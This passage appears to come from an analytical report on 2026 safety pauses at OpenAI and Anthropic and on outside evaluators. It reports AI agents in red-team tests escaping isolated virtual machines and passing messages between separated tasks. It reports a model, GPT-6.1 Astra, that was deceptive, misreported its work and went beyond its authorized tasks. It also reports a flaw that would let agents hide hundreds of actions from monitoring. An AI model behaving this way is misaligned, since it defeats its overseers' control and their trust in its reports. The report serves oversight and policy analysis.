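OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it moved training offline, replacing the live internet with stored copies of web pages, and had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws the agents had found. It admits that future models may find other gaps.

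An incident caused this stop, and its end depended on test results. This was a better approach than before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff patched the weaknesses they knew about and carried on.

The pause also bears on the argument that safeguards are too burdensome for a company to adopt alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) quotes remarks made to Fortune by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who had doubted whether cutting training off from the internet was worth the burden for a single company. He said it might mean moving the research teams into the data centres. OpenAI avoided that by finding a less burdensome method that keeps some necessary connections. It was also no longer acting alone by the time of its announcement, because Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

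Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments falls somewhere between an incident and a test. A safety check had fallen behind production, but someone noticed the boundary Rasmussen describes, and the company held production back until the check caught up.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately reported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first.

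Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on honesty about its work.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a test can stop a launch. No one outside the company is reported to have been harmed by the model, and the timing was awkward because OpenAI's developer conference was the next day. Jackson notes that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. He also considers the suspicion that OpenAI wanted the publicity, and points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

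There are still reasons not to read too much into OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before, so it had a leading model to sell in the meantime. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so the commercial and safety reasons partly overlapped. OpenAI also did not stop development, and it plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The model missed an internal standard, which OpenAI could lower next time, and outsiders would find out only if somebody told them.

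Jackson thinks OpenAI's decision was right, but the main objection is that OpenAI should not be the one to decide. Its rivals have a strong incentive to exploit the delay. If a government could assess models before release, companies would no longer gain by being less careful.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models intended for release, summer | The Hugging Face incident, on OpenAI's later account | Two weeks |
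| Astra work without the new security controls, from 7 August | Tests of Astra | Varied by job |
| OpenAI's largest training run | The incident and the tests together | Until 28 August |
| Changes to Anthropic's training environments | A backlog in vetting | About a month |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September | An incident | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests | Still held back on 18 November |

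A stop prompted by an incident comes after the margin has run out, so it can limit further damage but not prevent the first harm. The stops that followed tests came earlier. They also show that a leading company can pause for a few weeks and stay among the leaders, which weakens the collective action argument against short pauses. They are not evidence about a six-month pause, which is closer to what Anthropic said it feared.

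### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and submit its models to outside evaluation. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI took about two months to put its pledge into its November contracts with Apollo Research and three other assessors. Nothing made public about these contracts gives the assessors the power to delay a launch, so OpenAI would still decide whether to stop.

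Anthropic's pledge is harder to track. METR carried out two investigations at the company, one of the break-ins and one of the pace of research. Each addressed a particular question, and it isn't clear that either was the standing presence Amodei had proposed.

A pilot review at OpenAI suggests what such evaluators could add. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had relied partly on that monitoring when it let Astra work continue in August, so if the weakness already existed then, the protection was weaker than the company believed. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched everything that affected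 its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, which evaluators who stayed on after the review could do.
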